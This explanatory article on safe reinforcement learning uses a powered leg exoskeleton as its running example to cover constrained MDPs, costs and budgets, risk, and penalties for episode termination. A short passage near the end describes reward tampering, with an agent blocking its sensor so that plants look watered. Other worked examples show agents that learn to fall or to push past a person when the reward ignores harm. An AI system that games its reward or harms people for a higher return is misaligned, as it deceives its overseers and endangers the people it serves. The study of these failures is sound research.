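# Safe reinforcement learning: protecting the agent and respecting external constraints while learning high-reward policies

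## What does it mean for a learning agent to be safe?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program isn't shown the right action, but receives a number after each action it tries and learns to choose actions that bring high numbers. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to do this without causing damage, both during and after learning. The program may damage the machine it controls, harm people or objects around it, or break external rules. A disastrous trial in a simulator only requires a restart, but on a physical machine that a person is wearing, it can burn out a motor or cause a fall.

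A powered leg exoskeleton is a good running example. It is a wearable frame with motors at the joints that add torque (turning force) to what the wearer's own muscles produce. The control problem is to decide, many times a second, how much torque to add. The extra torque makes walking easier if it comes at the right moment but works against the leg otherwise. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, describe the newest of these devices as wearable agents that can perceive, decide and adapt to their environment.

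### The vocabulary, on one device

In *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for an exoskeleton that assists both hips. Their design gives real values for most of the basic terms.

Strictly, the *agent* is only the learning system that chooses the actions, which here is the exoskeleton's software. Its *environment* is everything the software cannot change at will, which in the mathematics usually includes the motors, sensors and frame as well as the wearer. Writers on safety often use "agent" more broadly, to mean the learning system together with the robot body it controls, and in this sense an agent can fall or burn out a motor. The *state* is everything about the current situation that matters for what happens next. The exoskeleton senses only a small part of it, the angle and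 angular velocity of each hip, 100 times a second. The *action* is a pair of torques, one per hip. For each hip, the controller outputs a number between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by a maximum torque, which was 12 newton-metres in the last stage of training. That is about the torque produced by a 1.2-kilogram weight at the end of a one-metre horizontal lever.

The agent receives a *reward*, a score for that step, after each action. Li and colleagues combined several weighted terms in theirs. The score rises when the torque pushes the leg in the direction it is already moving. It falls with hip muscle activity, torque beyond a threshold, sudden changes between consecutive commands, and foot forces above 1.2 times body weight. The wearer at this stage was a computer model with 22 muscles, so the software could read muscle activity directly.

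A *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may specify a single action for each state or a probability for each possible action, and in current work it is usually a neural network. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a walk that lasts until time runs out or the wearer falls. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. For example, the exoskeleton might start its push a little earlier in the stride than it ever has, which could reduce the wearer's effort or make the wearer stumble.

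The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps a second, a reward one second ahead counts for about 37 per cent of a reward now. The ordinary objective of reinforcement learning is then:

maximize over π:  J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

In words, the goal is to find the policy π with the largest expected return J. The terms r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at the first, second and third steps. E is the expectation, the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. An average is necessary because the same policy on the same wearer never produces the same walk twice. The standard model behind the formula is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state-action pair,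 and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action.

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this objective risk-neutral because it doesn't account for how widely returns spread around their average. They repeat an example from Matthias Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another has 310 (plus a small term that both share). The first policy ranks higher under this objective, even though its worst-case return is 44 and the second policy's is still 310.

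### Costs and budgets

One way to make the exoskeleton safer is to penalize unsafe behavior in the reward, as Li and colleagues did for excess torque and sudden changes. This practice is common. In *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026), the reward for another hip controller falls when a joint moves outside the range of −30° to 2.5° and when the torque jumps.

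Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to relying on reward deductions of this kind. A designer who wants to keep the wearer's hip within its range must choose a penalty weight, and no calculation made before training shows which weight is right. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, but if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing, since the easiest way to avoid the deduction is to do very little. Even a weight that produces a careful policy by the end of training does not limit unsafe behaviour during training. They propose measuring how well the agent does the task separately from how often it breaks a limit.

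The standard model with two accounts is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, which goes back to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. A *cost* is a score for breaking a limit, kept apart from the reward, and a *budget* is the most cost that the designer will accept. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the CMDP the prevalent formalism in the field. In slightly simplified notation, it reads:

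maximize over π:  J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ  for i = 1, …, m

The first line is the ordinary objective in shorter form. Σ means "add up over all steps t", sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and r(sₜ, aₜ) is the resulting reward. In the second line, cᵢ is the i-th cost, Cᵢ(π) is the expected total of that cost under the policy π, dᵢ is its budget, and m is the number of limits. Together, the two lines define the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep the expected total of every cost within its budget.

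On the exoskeleton, c₁ could be 1 at each time step when a hip is past its safe angle and 0 otherwise, and c₂ could likewise be 1 when a motor is overheated. The formula treats the wearer's hip and the device's motor the same way. People have to choose the budgets, because the formula doesn't determine them.

The second line limits only the expected cost, so a single walk can exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent knows two ways of assisting a walk: a vigorous one with a return of 100 and a cost of 40, which is over the budget, and a gentle one with a return of 60 and a cost of 10. An agent that tosses a coin before each walk to choose between them has an average return of 80 and an average cost of exactly 25, so it stays within the budget and does better than the gentle one alone. Altman's theory confirms that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomize like this.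 But half of this agent's walks have a cost of 40, which matters to the wearer, who experiences each walk individually.

Some limits therefore need a *state-wise constraint*, which must hold at every step, not only on average. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot joint's torque limit, since exceeding it even once can permanently damage the hardware. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven common formulations, which differ in whether the limit applies to a total or to each step, and in whether it must hold on average or with certainty. Most benchmarks are still built around a limit on the average total. In Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks published by Ray and colleagues, the customary limit is 25 per episode. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026)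 still uses a limit of 25 to evaluate its methods on eight tasks from the later Safety Gymnasium.

### Error states and risk

An *unsafe state* is one in which the agent or something outside it suffers damage or injury, or in which a stated limit is broken. A walking agent that bends its hip slightly too far for a tenth of a second is in an unsafe state but keeps walking, whereas a fall that causes an injury ends the walk.

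For harm that ends the episode there is an older and sharper definition. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, work with *error states*, which are undesirable or dangerous to enter. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, take over the idea and state it as follows. Let Φ (phi) be the set of error states. When the agent reaches one, its control ends, with damage or injury to "the agent, the learning system or any external entities". Let Γ (capital gamma) be the set of states in which an episode ends normally, without damage. The *risk* of a state s under a policy π is then:

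ρ(s) = the probability that an episode which starts in s and follows π ends in Φ

The risk is 1 inside Φ and 0 inside Γ. Everywhere else, it depends on the policy and equals the average risk of the states that may come next. A state can therefore carry a high risk before anything has gone wrong. For example, if the wearer's toe catches on a kerb, nobody is hurt yet, but the risk may be large if the policy keeps pushing the leg forward and small if it cuts the torque.

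Risk covers the whole run, not just the next step, which matters a great deal for a machine that acts 100 times a second. If each step independently carries a one-in-a-million chance of an injurious fall, then at the start of a ten-minute walk, which has 60,000 steps, the risk of such a fall is about 6 per cent.

Geibel and Wysotzki also showed that risk fits into the constrained model. The agent receives a cost of 1 when it enters an error state and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. Since an error state ends the episode, the total cost is 1 if the episode ends in an error state and 0 otherwise, so the average total cost is the probability of ending in an error state. Keeping this risk below a threshold that the user chooses is then a CMDP constraint, with the threshold as the budget.

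The equality fails for unsafe states that do not end the episode, because the agent can enter them repeatedly. Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is still at most the expected number of steps the agent spends in such states. If the expected number is 0.05, then at most one walk in twenty includes any unsafe step. But knowing that one walk in twenty is unsafe does not put the same limit on the expected number, because that walk might contain a single unsafe step or several hundred.

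### Safe while learning, safe in use

The most cited definition of safe reinforcement learning comes from the 2015 survey by García and Fernández, which describes it as learning policies that maximize the expected return in problems where a system should perform reasonably well "and/or respect safety constraints", while it is learning "and/or" once it is in use. This definition makes the field broad, since it includes methods that address either goal or both, during learning, deployment, or both.

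Safe reinforcement learning includes work that sets no explicit limits but requires reasonable performance. An exoskeleton meets this requirement if, while learning, it never assists much worse than the controller it replaced. Some researchers treat a drop in return as the thing to prevent. Other work sets explicit limits and requires little performance beyond them. The definition also includes a high return because an exoskeleton that never switched its motors on would respect every torque limit. Many projects aim for both reasonable performance and respect for explicit limits.

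The second "and/or" concerns when the agent must be safe. Kushwaha and colleagues' definition is stricter, requiring the agent to satisfy its constraints during both training and deployment. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) also holds that safety matters in both phases for physical systems, but notes that the methods differ. Some aim to prevent violations during training, while others violate the constraints during training but still produce a final policy that satisfies them.

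The formulas make that second outcome easy to understand. The constraint Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ describes a policy, and the agent has to find out which policies satisfy it. If the agent starts with no knowledge of the task, it can only estimate a cost from episodes in which it may incur that cost. For example, it has to trip the wearer to learn which torque does so, and the finished policy is safe partly because of such failures. García and Fernández explain in their earlier paper that, without prior knowledge, an agent that explores at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. Exploration adds another danger because many methods mix random actions into the policy during training and drop them afterwards. García and Fernández warn in the same paper that such actions may make a helicopter crash constantly while it learns to hover.

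Experiments show how long the unsafe period can last. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) tested three methods on simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gym, with added obstacles and the usual budget of 25. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) and LAMBDA needed roughly 1.5 million of the 5 million training steps before they met the budget. Only the paper's own method, CERL, stayed within it throughout. The figure does not carry over from a simple simulated robot to a human leg, but for scale, an exoskeleton taking 100 training steps a second would complete 1.5 million in a little over four hours of walking.

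Including a constraint in the objective also does not ensure that the finished policy obeys it. In the Safety Gym experiments of *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), CPO and another constrained method broke the limit most often early in training, but continued to break it after their policies had settled.

Testing only the finished policy would miss failures during training. Two exoskeletons could learn identical policies even if one caused three falls along the way and the other caused three hundred. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both the final policy's costs and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also suggest counting violations of each limit separately, so that one injury is not lost among a hundred warm-motor violations. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), it illustrated the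 aim with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

On real equipment, the two phases also overlap. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that many real systems have no separate training environment, so every exploratory action has real consequences. The hip exoskeleton is a mixed case. Its controller learned the timing of the torque in simulation, where a fall hurts nobody. Li and colleagues then continued the learning on six able-bodied people. Each wearer compared pairs of settings and said which felt better, while the software searched for the strength of assistance that person preferred. This stage adjusted only two numbers, one for bending the hip and one for extending it, but the settings were now being tested on people.

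## How does the agent's own integrity differ from an external constraint?

Once the hip exoskeleton left the simulator, a bad setting could harm the machine or its wearer. Too much torque, for example, might overheat a motor, crack a gear or strain a hip. *Agent integrity* means that the agent's own body and software are undamaged and that it can go on acting and learning. An *external constraint* is a limit on the agent's behaviour that protects people, objects or rules outside it. "Agent" is meant broadly here and includes the robot body. The standard formulas do not distinguish between integrity and external constraints, but an engineer setting limits on a real device soon has to.

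### Both kinds of harm in the literature

García and Fernández use a single set of error states for both damage to the agent and damage to anything outside it. They tested their method on four simulated tasks, in which the agent had to park a car without crashing, keep a pole balanced, hover a helicopter without crashing and manage a business without going bankrupt. A helicopter crash destroys the agent's body and might kill somebody on the ground, while a fallen pole hurts nobody, but both count as error states and end the episode.

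Several later authors do separate the two, at least in words. In examples from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, limits on temperature and contact force and a minimum battery level protect the system itself, while avoiding moving obstacles and limiting the speed of the end effector (the hand or tool at the tip of a robot arm) protect its surroundings. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that a state or action can be unsafe for the robot itself or for elements of its environment, and count human safety as a further concern. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, built a safety filter, a layer that checks each command at run time and changes it as little as needed to keep within the limits. They note that a limit may prevent hardware damage, protect people and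 surroundings, or mark what the machine can physically do. On an exoskeleton, one torque limit may serve all of these purposes.

Papers that give a single example of a safety constraint often show only protection of the agent or only protection of its surroundings. In *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a robot arm must avoid hitting fragile objects and people nearby. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) also uses a robot arm, but there the arm should also avoid colliding with itself and keep its joint torques below certain thresholds. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), a longer follow-up to the work of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, gives more weight to protecting the agent. Its simulated tasks limit the joint angles and joint speeds of a walking figure and the forces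 on the feet of a four-legged one. The stated purpose of these limits is "to avoid self-harm", but they appear under the heading "Satisfying Environmental Constraints".

Whether a constraint is external, in the sense defined above, depends on whom or what it protects, not on where it is implemented. *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) places a model of permitted behaviour outside the learning program, where it can hide part of what the agent observes or replace an action the agent has chosen. This model is external in location, but it could protect the robot's own gearbox just as well as a bystander.

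### Why the formulas cannot tell them apart

Wachi and colleagues write the most common kind of constraint in a CMDP as a triple: a cost function, a discount factor and a budget. There is no fourth entry for the person or thing at risk. Take the exoskeleton's two costs from earlier, c₁ for a hip past its safe angle and c₂ for an overheated motor. With budgets d₁ and d₂, the set of permitted policies is:

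Π_C = { π : C₁(π) ≤ d₁ and C₂(π) ≤ d₂ }

The learning algorithm searches this set for the policy with the highest return. Swapping the labels "hip" and "motor" in the designer's notes, while leaving the two functions and budgets as they are, doesn't change the set, so the best policy stays the same. Wachi and colleagues use this kind of test to compare formulations. They call one formulation transformable into another if every constraint in the first has a counterpart in the second that permits exactly the same policies. By this test, a limit that protects the machine and a limit that protects the wearer are the same constraint whenever their functions and budgets match.

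You can't tell a limit's purpose from its form either, since a designer can apply a per-episode or a per-step limit to a motor or to a hip. Wachi and colleagues prove that a cap on the total cost of every episode is equivalent to a limit at each step, where the agent tracks its remaining budget and no step's cost may exceed it. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, an agent that has already accumulated a cost of 24 may add at most 1 on its next step.

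The distinction between the agent's integrity and an external constraint is already blurred in the mathematics, which usually counts the robot's body as part of the environment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto state this convention in their standard textbook, in a passage quoted in the forum thread *The definition of self*. Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent whose actions are the voltages applied to a robot arm's motors. Under this convention, a burnt motor and a person's bruised hip are both events in the environment.

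ArtInt's *Agents and Environments*, from an online textbook, uses the opposite convention, in which the agent consists of a body and a controller, but the mathematics hardly changes. In one of the ArtInt examples, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares where monsters may appear and damage it. Two components of the state give the agent's position, a third gives the position of a prize, and a fourth is true if the agent is damaged. The fourth component doubles the number of states from 125 to 250. A damaged agent that meets another monster receives a reward of −10, and a visit to the repair station sets the component back to false. A component for a damaged bystander would work the same way.

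### Adding the costs together

A CMDP with several budgets keeps different harms separate, even if the algorithm has no information about what they are. Adding the harms together loses that separation too. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained simulated household robots to move and pick up objects by following instructions phrased like speech. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and text into movements, controls each robot. The risks they name are harm to the environment, to the robot itself and to humans. Their unsafe events include getting stuck in a corner, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking a precariously placed knife off a table, and touching an active stovetop. Each violation has a cost of 1, and their main safety measure is the total cost across all types of violation.

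On the object-finding task, the cumulative cost averaged 12.356 per episode for an earlier method trained only for task success, and 1.854 for SafeVLA. This is a large improvement, and much of the behaviour it eliminated was surely worth eliminating. But the remaining cost could come mostly from harmless bumps in a corner or mostly from broken glass. Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20 per cent of the earlier method's cost, about 2.3 on this task, to avoid picking an arbitrary absolute number. The budget therefore depends on how badly another robot behaved, not on how many accidents a household would accept. *ShieldVLA* (2026) lowers the cumulative cost by a further 57 per cent on average compared with SafeVLA, but what remains could still be mostly harmless or mostly serious.

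An invented example with the exoskeleton shows how limiting only the sum of warm-motor steps and stumbles can lead to the wrong policy. Under policy A, an average walk includes 18 steps with a warm motor and no stumbles. Under policy B, it includes 9 steps with a warm motor and 6 stumbles. Both policies satisfy a limit of 20 on the sum, since A totals 18 and B totals 15. If B has the higher return, the algorithm selects B, which keeps the motor cooler but makes the wearer stumble. Separate limits of 20 for warm steps and 0 for stumbles would rule B out. The designer would choose the zero knowing that stumbles affect a person, though the algorithm would still have no information about that difference.

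### What a cost leaves out

A limit's cost function leaves out several things the designer has to know, starting with who bears the loss. The device's owner pays for a burnt motor and can buy another, but the wearer has to live with an injured knee. Who bears the loss also affects who may relax the limit. An owner can decide to run a motor hot and replace it sooner, but has no right to take a similar risk with somebody else's knee.

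A violation may also end the learning. In one of Leike and colleagues' test problems, a robot has to reach a goal on an island, and entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. The designers give it a safety signal, its distance to the nearest water, which must stay above zero even while it learns. Such damage interrupts data collection and, in ordinary tasks, also cuts off later reward. Harm to others may have neither effect. An exoskeleton that bends its wearer's knee three degrees too far still collects its reward as usual, unless the designer has added a reward term for the knee.

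Limits also differ in how precisely they are known. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish explicit constraints, which a program can check with a formula, from implicit ones, which require it to first learn a function that separates safe from unsafe. A maximum motor torque is explicit because the manufacturer prints it in the datasheet. A constraint against tipping the wearer over is implicit because the program has to learn which pushes would do so at a given moment. Machine limits are more often explicit, but there are exceptions on both sides. A legal speed limit is an external constraint with an exact number, and when a worn gear will fail is not listed in any datasheet.

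The sensors also matter, because a cost function can only count what the device detects. Motors often carry temperature sensors, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that a physical system usually has no measurement of the wear on its motors and joints. No sensor on the frame measures pain, so the device depends on the wearer to report it, and the report comes after the movement that hurt.

Finally, the designer must decide whether the agent may trade small violations for reward. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe *budgeted* Markov decision processes, in which the agent learns a policy for every level of the budget and the user then picks the level with the best balance. They consider this realistic because many limits aren't absolute, and people may accept a small violation for a large gain. The electric car of Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez has a limit on total energy use, since it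 must reach a charger before its battery runs out. It can use more energy on one hill if it uses less on the next. Such a trade makes no sense for a knee ligament, because gentle steps afterward don't repair the damage.

The table applies these questions to a knee exoskeleton. The entries are typical rather than universal, since devices and wearers differ.

| Limit | Who bears the loss | Does a violation stop the learning? | Where the limit comes from | How the device detects a violation | May it trade small violations for reward? |
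|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor heat | The owner | Not if the motor is only warm; a burnt motor stops it until repair | Datasheet | Temperature sensor, or an estimate from the current | Often, for short periods below the damage point |
| Joint stops of the frame | The owner, and the wearer if a stop breaks | A light touch doesn't; a hard impact may bend the frame | Design drawings | Angle sensor at the joint | Light contact perhaps, at the price of wear |
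| Wearer's knee range | The wearer | Often not, so the harm can repeat | A clinician's measurement, which can change between sessions | Angle sensor, which measures the frame rather than the knee; the wearer's report of pain | No |
| Wearer's balance | The wearer | A fall ends the walk and perhaps the study | No exact number; the designer or the agent has to estimate it | Indirectly, from motion sensors and foot forces | Normal sway is harmless; a fall is never an acceptable price |

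The joint stops and the knee range are almost identical in the software because both limit the angle measured by one sensor. Suppose the stops let the frame bend to 120 degrees, but a wearer recovering from surgery can safely bend the knee only to 90. Only the tighter limit of 90 affects the policy. If the designer enters just "angle ≤ 90", the next engineer can't tell whether the number protects a person or a piece of metal. A physiotherapist may later want to raise the limit to 110 and has the right to do so, but nobody should raise it past 120 without changing the frame. The straps also slip, so the knee may be at 92 degrees when the sensor reads 89. The wearer's limit therefore needs a safety margin that the frame's limit does not.

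### Borderline cases

Self-collision seems to belong wholly to integrity, since a robot arm that strikes its own base hurts nobody else. Its mathematics, however, is that of avoiding an obstacle. Muraccioli and colleagues express both a joint limit and a self-collision limit as a quantity h that must not fall below zero:

joint limit:  h = q₊ − q

self-collision:  h = e − dₛ

In the first line, q is the joint's position and q₊ its upper limit. In the second, e is the smallest distance between two parts of the robot and dₛ is a safety margin. The filter applies the same rule to both, which slows the approach as h nears zero. The second line would still work if one of the two parts were a bystander's arm. The robot can calculate where its own parts are from its joint sensors, but it would need a camera or something similar to find the bystander.

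A humanoid that falls onto someone harms both itself and the person. The tasks in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* include a "dangerous fall" limit for walking figures, which protects only the agent because the simulation contains no people. In a workshop, the designer could set two limits, one on all falls and one on falls with a person within reach. A fall onto someone would count against both. The first limit might allow a few falls a year, and the second should allow none. The two harms can also share a cause. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, note that a system with a poor model of its own body may harm itself or others, for instance when it fails to foresee the effect of moving a heavy arm.

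In a wearable device, the physical boundary is useless for distinguishing the agent's own integrity from an external constraint. Straps join the frame to the leg so that they move together, and the wearer's muscles supply part of the torque. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues observe that it can be hard to determine where a system starts and ends when it interacts closely with humans. A model that predicts the movement should include both the frame and the leg, but for safety it is better to ask who is harmed if a limit is violated. Exceeding the knee's range harms the wearer, so that range is an external constraint even though the knee is inside the moving machine.

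When the agent is an implant, losing its integrity also harms the patient. For example, too much electric charge from a nerve stimulator can corrode its electrode and injure the surrounding tissue. Even if the tissue is unharmed, a surgeon may have to operate to replace the electrode. The same is true to a lesser degree of an exoskeleton motor that cuts out in mid-stride. When a person depends on the device in this way, the designer has to protect its vital parts as strictly as the person, even if the datasheet allows looser limits.

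Integrity also applies to the agent's software. In the whisky and gold problem of Leike and colleagues, an agent walks towards a gold coin worth 50 points and passes a flask of whisky worth 5. Drinking the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it moves mostly at random and takes much longer to reach the coin. Q-learning tends to miss this danger because it values each action as if the agent would behave perfectly afterwards, and a perfect agent would still walk straight to the gold. Sarsa learns that the whisky isn't worth drinking because it values the agent's actual behaviour, including its random moves. Other self-modifications could crash the program. Tampering with the reward is a related failure. In a second problem, the agent earns points for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can put a bucket over its head that makes all of them look watered. An exoskeleton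 rewarded for low muscle activity could likewise gain reward from a muscle sensor that has come loose. Its motors and frame would be intact, but it could no longer learn from what really happens, and the wearer would get worse assistance.

### Is one list of constraints enough?

There is a good case for dropping the distinction, because a designer can write every difference in the table into the model. If the loss is grave, the budget can be zero. If a violation ends the learning, the model can include a broken state that the agent cannot leave. If nobody knows the limit, the agent can learn the cost function, and if the wearer's safety must not be traded for reward, a state-wise constraint can replace the limit on an average. Once the model includes these differences, the label "internal" or "external" adds no information for the algorithm. A single list of limits also helps avoid conflicting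 corrections. Muraccioli and colleagues stack all their limits into one set of inequalities and solve one optimization problem at each control step. Separate checks for the robot and its surroundings might each approve a different correction, with no guarantee that either correction satisfies both checks.

This argument is right about the algorithm, but it assumes the list of constraints is complete and correct. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that operators and product managers often take safety constraints for granted and never specify them. An engineer working from datasheets will find the motor limits first, and a physical simulation that contains only a robot has joint angles and contact forces but no people to protect. Asking separately what could happen to the machine and to everyone else is a simple way to notice missing constraints.

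The label is also useful after training. If a limit fails, the right response to a hot motor is to let it cool or replace it, whereas an injury to the wearer is a reason to stop the trial. The single optimization problem may also have no solution, because one limit requires a movement that another forbids. Muraccioli and colleagues state that their guarantee no longer holds in that case and that safety then depends on fallback mechanisms. Someone has to decide beforehand whether to relax the machine's limit or the person's, and a list without labels gives no basis for that choice. The designer doesn't need two algorithms for this and can keep one list that gives each limit its own budget and violation count and records whom it protects and who may change it.

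## Does maximizing reward already make an agent protect itself?

Maximizing reward often makes an agent protect itself, even when the reward has no safety term. For example, an exoskeleton that burns out a motor ends the episode and earns no more reward, but it may keep earning reward after injuring the wearer's knee. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, warn that a robot exploring freely may damage itself "or worse harm people around it". A reward for the task alone discourages only the damage to the robot, unless the person's injury also ends the episode.

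The reason lies in how an agent values a step. Let r be the reward for the step and V the return that the agent expects from the next state onwards. Then:

value of a step after which the episode continues:  r + γV

value of a step that ends the episode:  r

The agent therefore loses γV when the episode ends. If it earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, its expected future reward is always about 100 points, and it loses 99 by falling. But if V is negative, the agent gains by ending the episode. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small test problems for learning algorithms, isolates this effect in a task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third, which ends the episode. The best policy is to keep alternating when every step earns +1 and to leave at once when every step earns −1.

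### A walk that doesn't pay

Suppose a walking robot needs 20 steps to reach a goal. Each step earns −1, which is a common way to encourage speed, and reaching the goal earns +10. Without discounting, walking to the goal returns 20 × (−1) + 10 = −10. The robot can also fall over at once, which ends the episode with a penalty of 5 and a return of −5. Since −5 is more than −10, a robot that maximizes its return falls over. If the designer raises the penalty above 10, walking has the higher return and the robot walks.

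If a person is in the robot's way and pushing past them saves four steps, the return rises to 16 × (−1) + 10 = −6. The push may hurt the person, but the reward has no term for that, so pushing is the better policy. Raising the fall penalty doesn't help the person, because the robot doesn't fall when it pushes past.

A shortcut over loose ground also saves four steps, but carries a 1 per cent chance of an immediate fall. If the fall penalty is P, the expected return of the shortcut is:

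0.99 × (−6) + 0.01 × (−P) = −5.94 − 0.01P

This beats the ordinary walk's −10 until P exceeds 406. A penalty of 50 stops the robot from throwing itself down but doesn't keep it off the loose ground.

| Policy | Return with a fall penalty of 5 | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall at once | −5 | −50 | −500 |
| Walk 20 steps | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Take the risky shortcut | −5.99 | −6.44 | −10.94 |
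| Push past the person | −6 | −6 | −6 |

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) calls a limit *loose* if the policy that is best for reward alone already respects it, and *tight* if that policy breaks it. A limit on how low a simulated walker's body may sink is usually loose, because a fallen walker earns little reward. A rule against touching lava is tight when the lava lies across the shortest route to a goal. In the example, "don't fall" is tight with a fall penalty of 5 and loose with a penalty of 500. "Don't push" is tight at any fall penalty above 6, because pushing is then the best policy.

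The problem of the robot that prefers to fall also arises in simulation. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) examined a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright, with a rule that ended the episode when it tilted more than 2 radians (about 115 degrees). When the pendulum incurred costs for leaving the upright position, the rule created a false solution in which it drove itself past the limit to avoid further costs. Converting the costs into rewards between 0 and 1 removed this false solution. The rule then made learning easier, because the pendulum could no longer collect reward while hanging downwards. The researchers thought earlier work had not sufficiently emphasized the danger of combining termination with negative rewards.

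### Bonuses for staying alive

One remedy is a *survival bonus*, a fixed reward b for every step before the episode ends. With it, the 20-step walk returns 20 × (b − 1) + 10, which beats a fall with a penalty of 5 once b exceeds 0.25. But if b exceeds 1, the net reward per step is positive, so the robot earns more by delaying its arrival at the goal. With b = 1.1 and a time limit of 200 steps, going straight to the goal returns 12, arriving on the last step returns 30, and never arriving still returns 20. A bonus of 0.5 removes the incentive to fall or delay, but the robot still gains 2 points by pushing past the person.

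Both errors occur in practice. In imitation learning, a program can learn its reward from an expert's demonstrations, and the designer may not notice whether the learned rewards are mostly positive or mostly negative. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared positive and negative rewards. With positive rewards, the agents failed every test task and ran each episode to the time limit. Negative rewards worked better in tasks where success was the only way to end an episode. When an episode could also end in other ways, agents with negative rewards tended to end it early and succeeded less often.

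A reward can also include a survival bonus that nobody intended. Designers of walking controllers often want to minimize effort, and may write the reward as 1 − effort to keep it positive. The added 1 also rewards the agent for staying alive. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that when violations reduce an agent's chance of survival, adding a constant to every reward raises the (scaled) objective by exactly that constant times the probability of survival.

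### How large must a penalty be?

Even on the robot's walk, different risks require very different penalties. A penalty above 10 prevents the deliberate fall, but deterring the robot from the shortcut with a 1 per cent risk takes a penalty above 406. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 4,006. To choose a penalty, the designer has to know how small a risk the robot might meet and how much time it might save by taking it.

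Discounting makes the problem worse when harm comes late. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives a penalty K at every step forever. Suppose an unsafe action leads into the trap within H steps. At best, the agent earns the highest possible reward, r_max, until then. A safe action earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step forever. The safe action is certain to be worth more if:

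K > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and 100 steps a second, a mistake that causes a failure one second later requires a penalty K of about 1.7. If the failure comes ten seconds later, K must exceed about 23,000. A stumble is like the first case, but a motor that slowly overheats is closer to the second, so it may need a much larger penalty even though the damage is no worse.

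Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty that works whatever the task's other rewards are. Their *Minmax penalty* depends on the lowest and highest rewards, R_MIN and R_MAX, and on two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it. The *controllability* C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of a safe ending. To find it, take any two policies, measure the difference between their chances of ending safely in the state where they differ most, and then find the pair with the smallest such difference. The penalty is:

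(R_MIN − R_MAX) × D / C, or R_MIN if that is lower

They prove that if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below this number, every optimal policy minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state. To see why, suppose an optimal policy were less safe than some other policy. In the state where they differ most, its chance of an unsafe ending would be higher by at least C, so the penalty would reduce its average return by more than (R_MAX − R_MIN) × D. The task's other rewards can't make up for this, because an episode lasts at most D steps on average and the policy can gain at most R_MAX − R_MIN per step.

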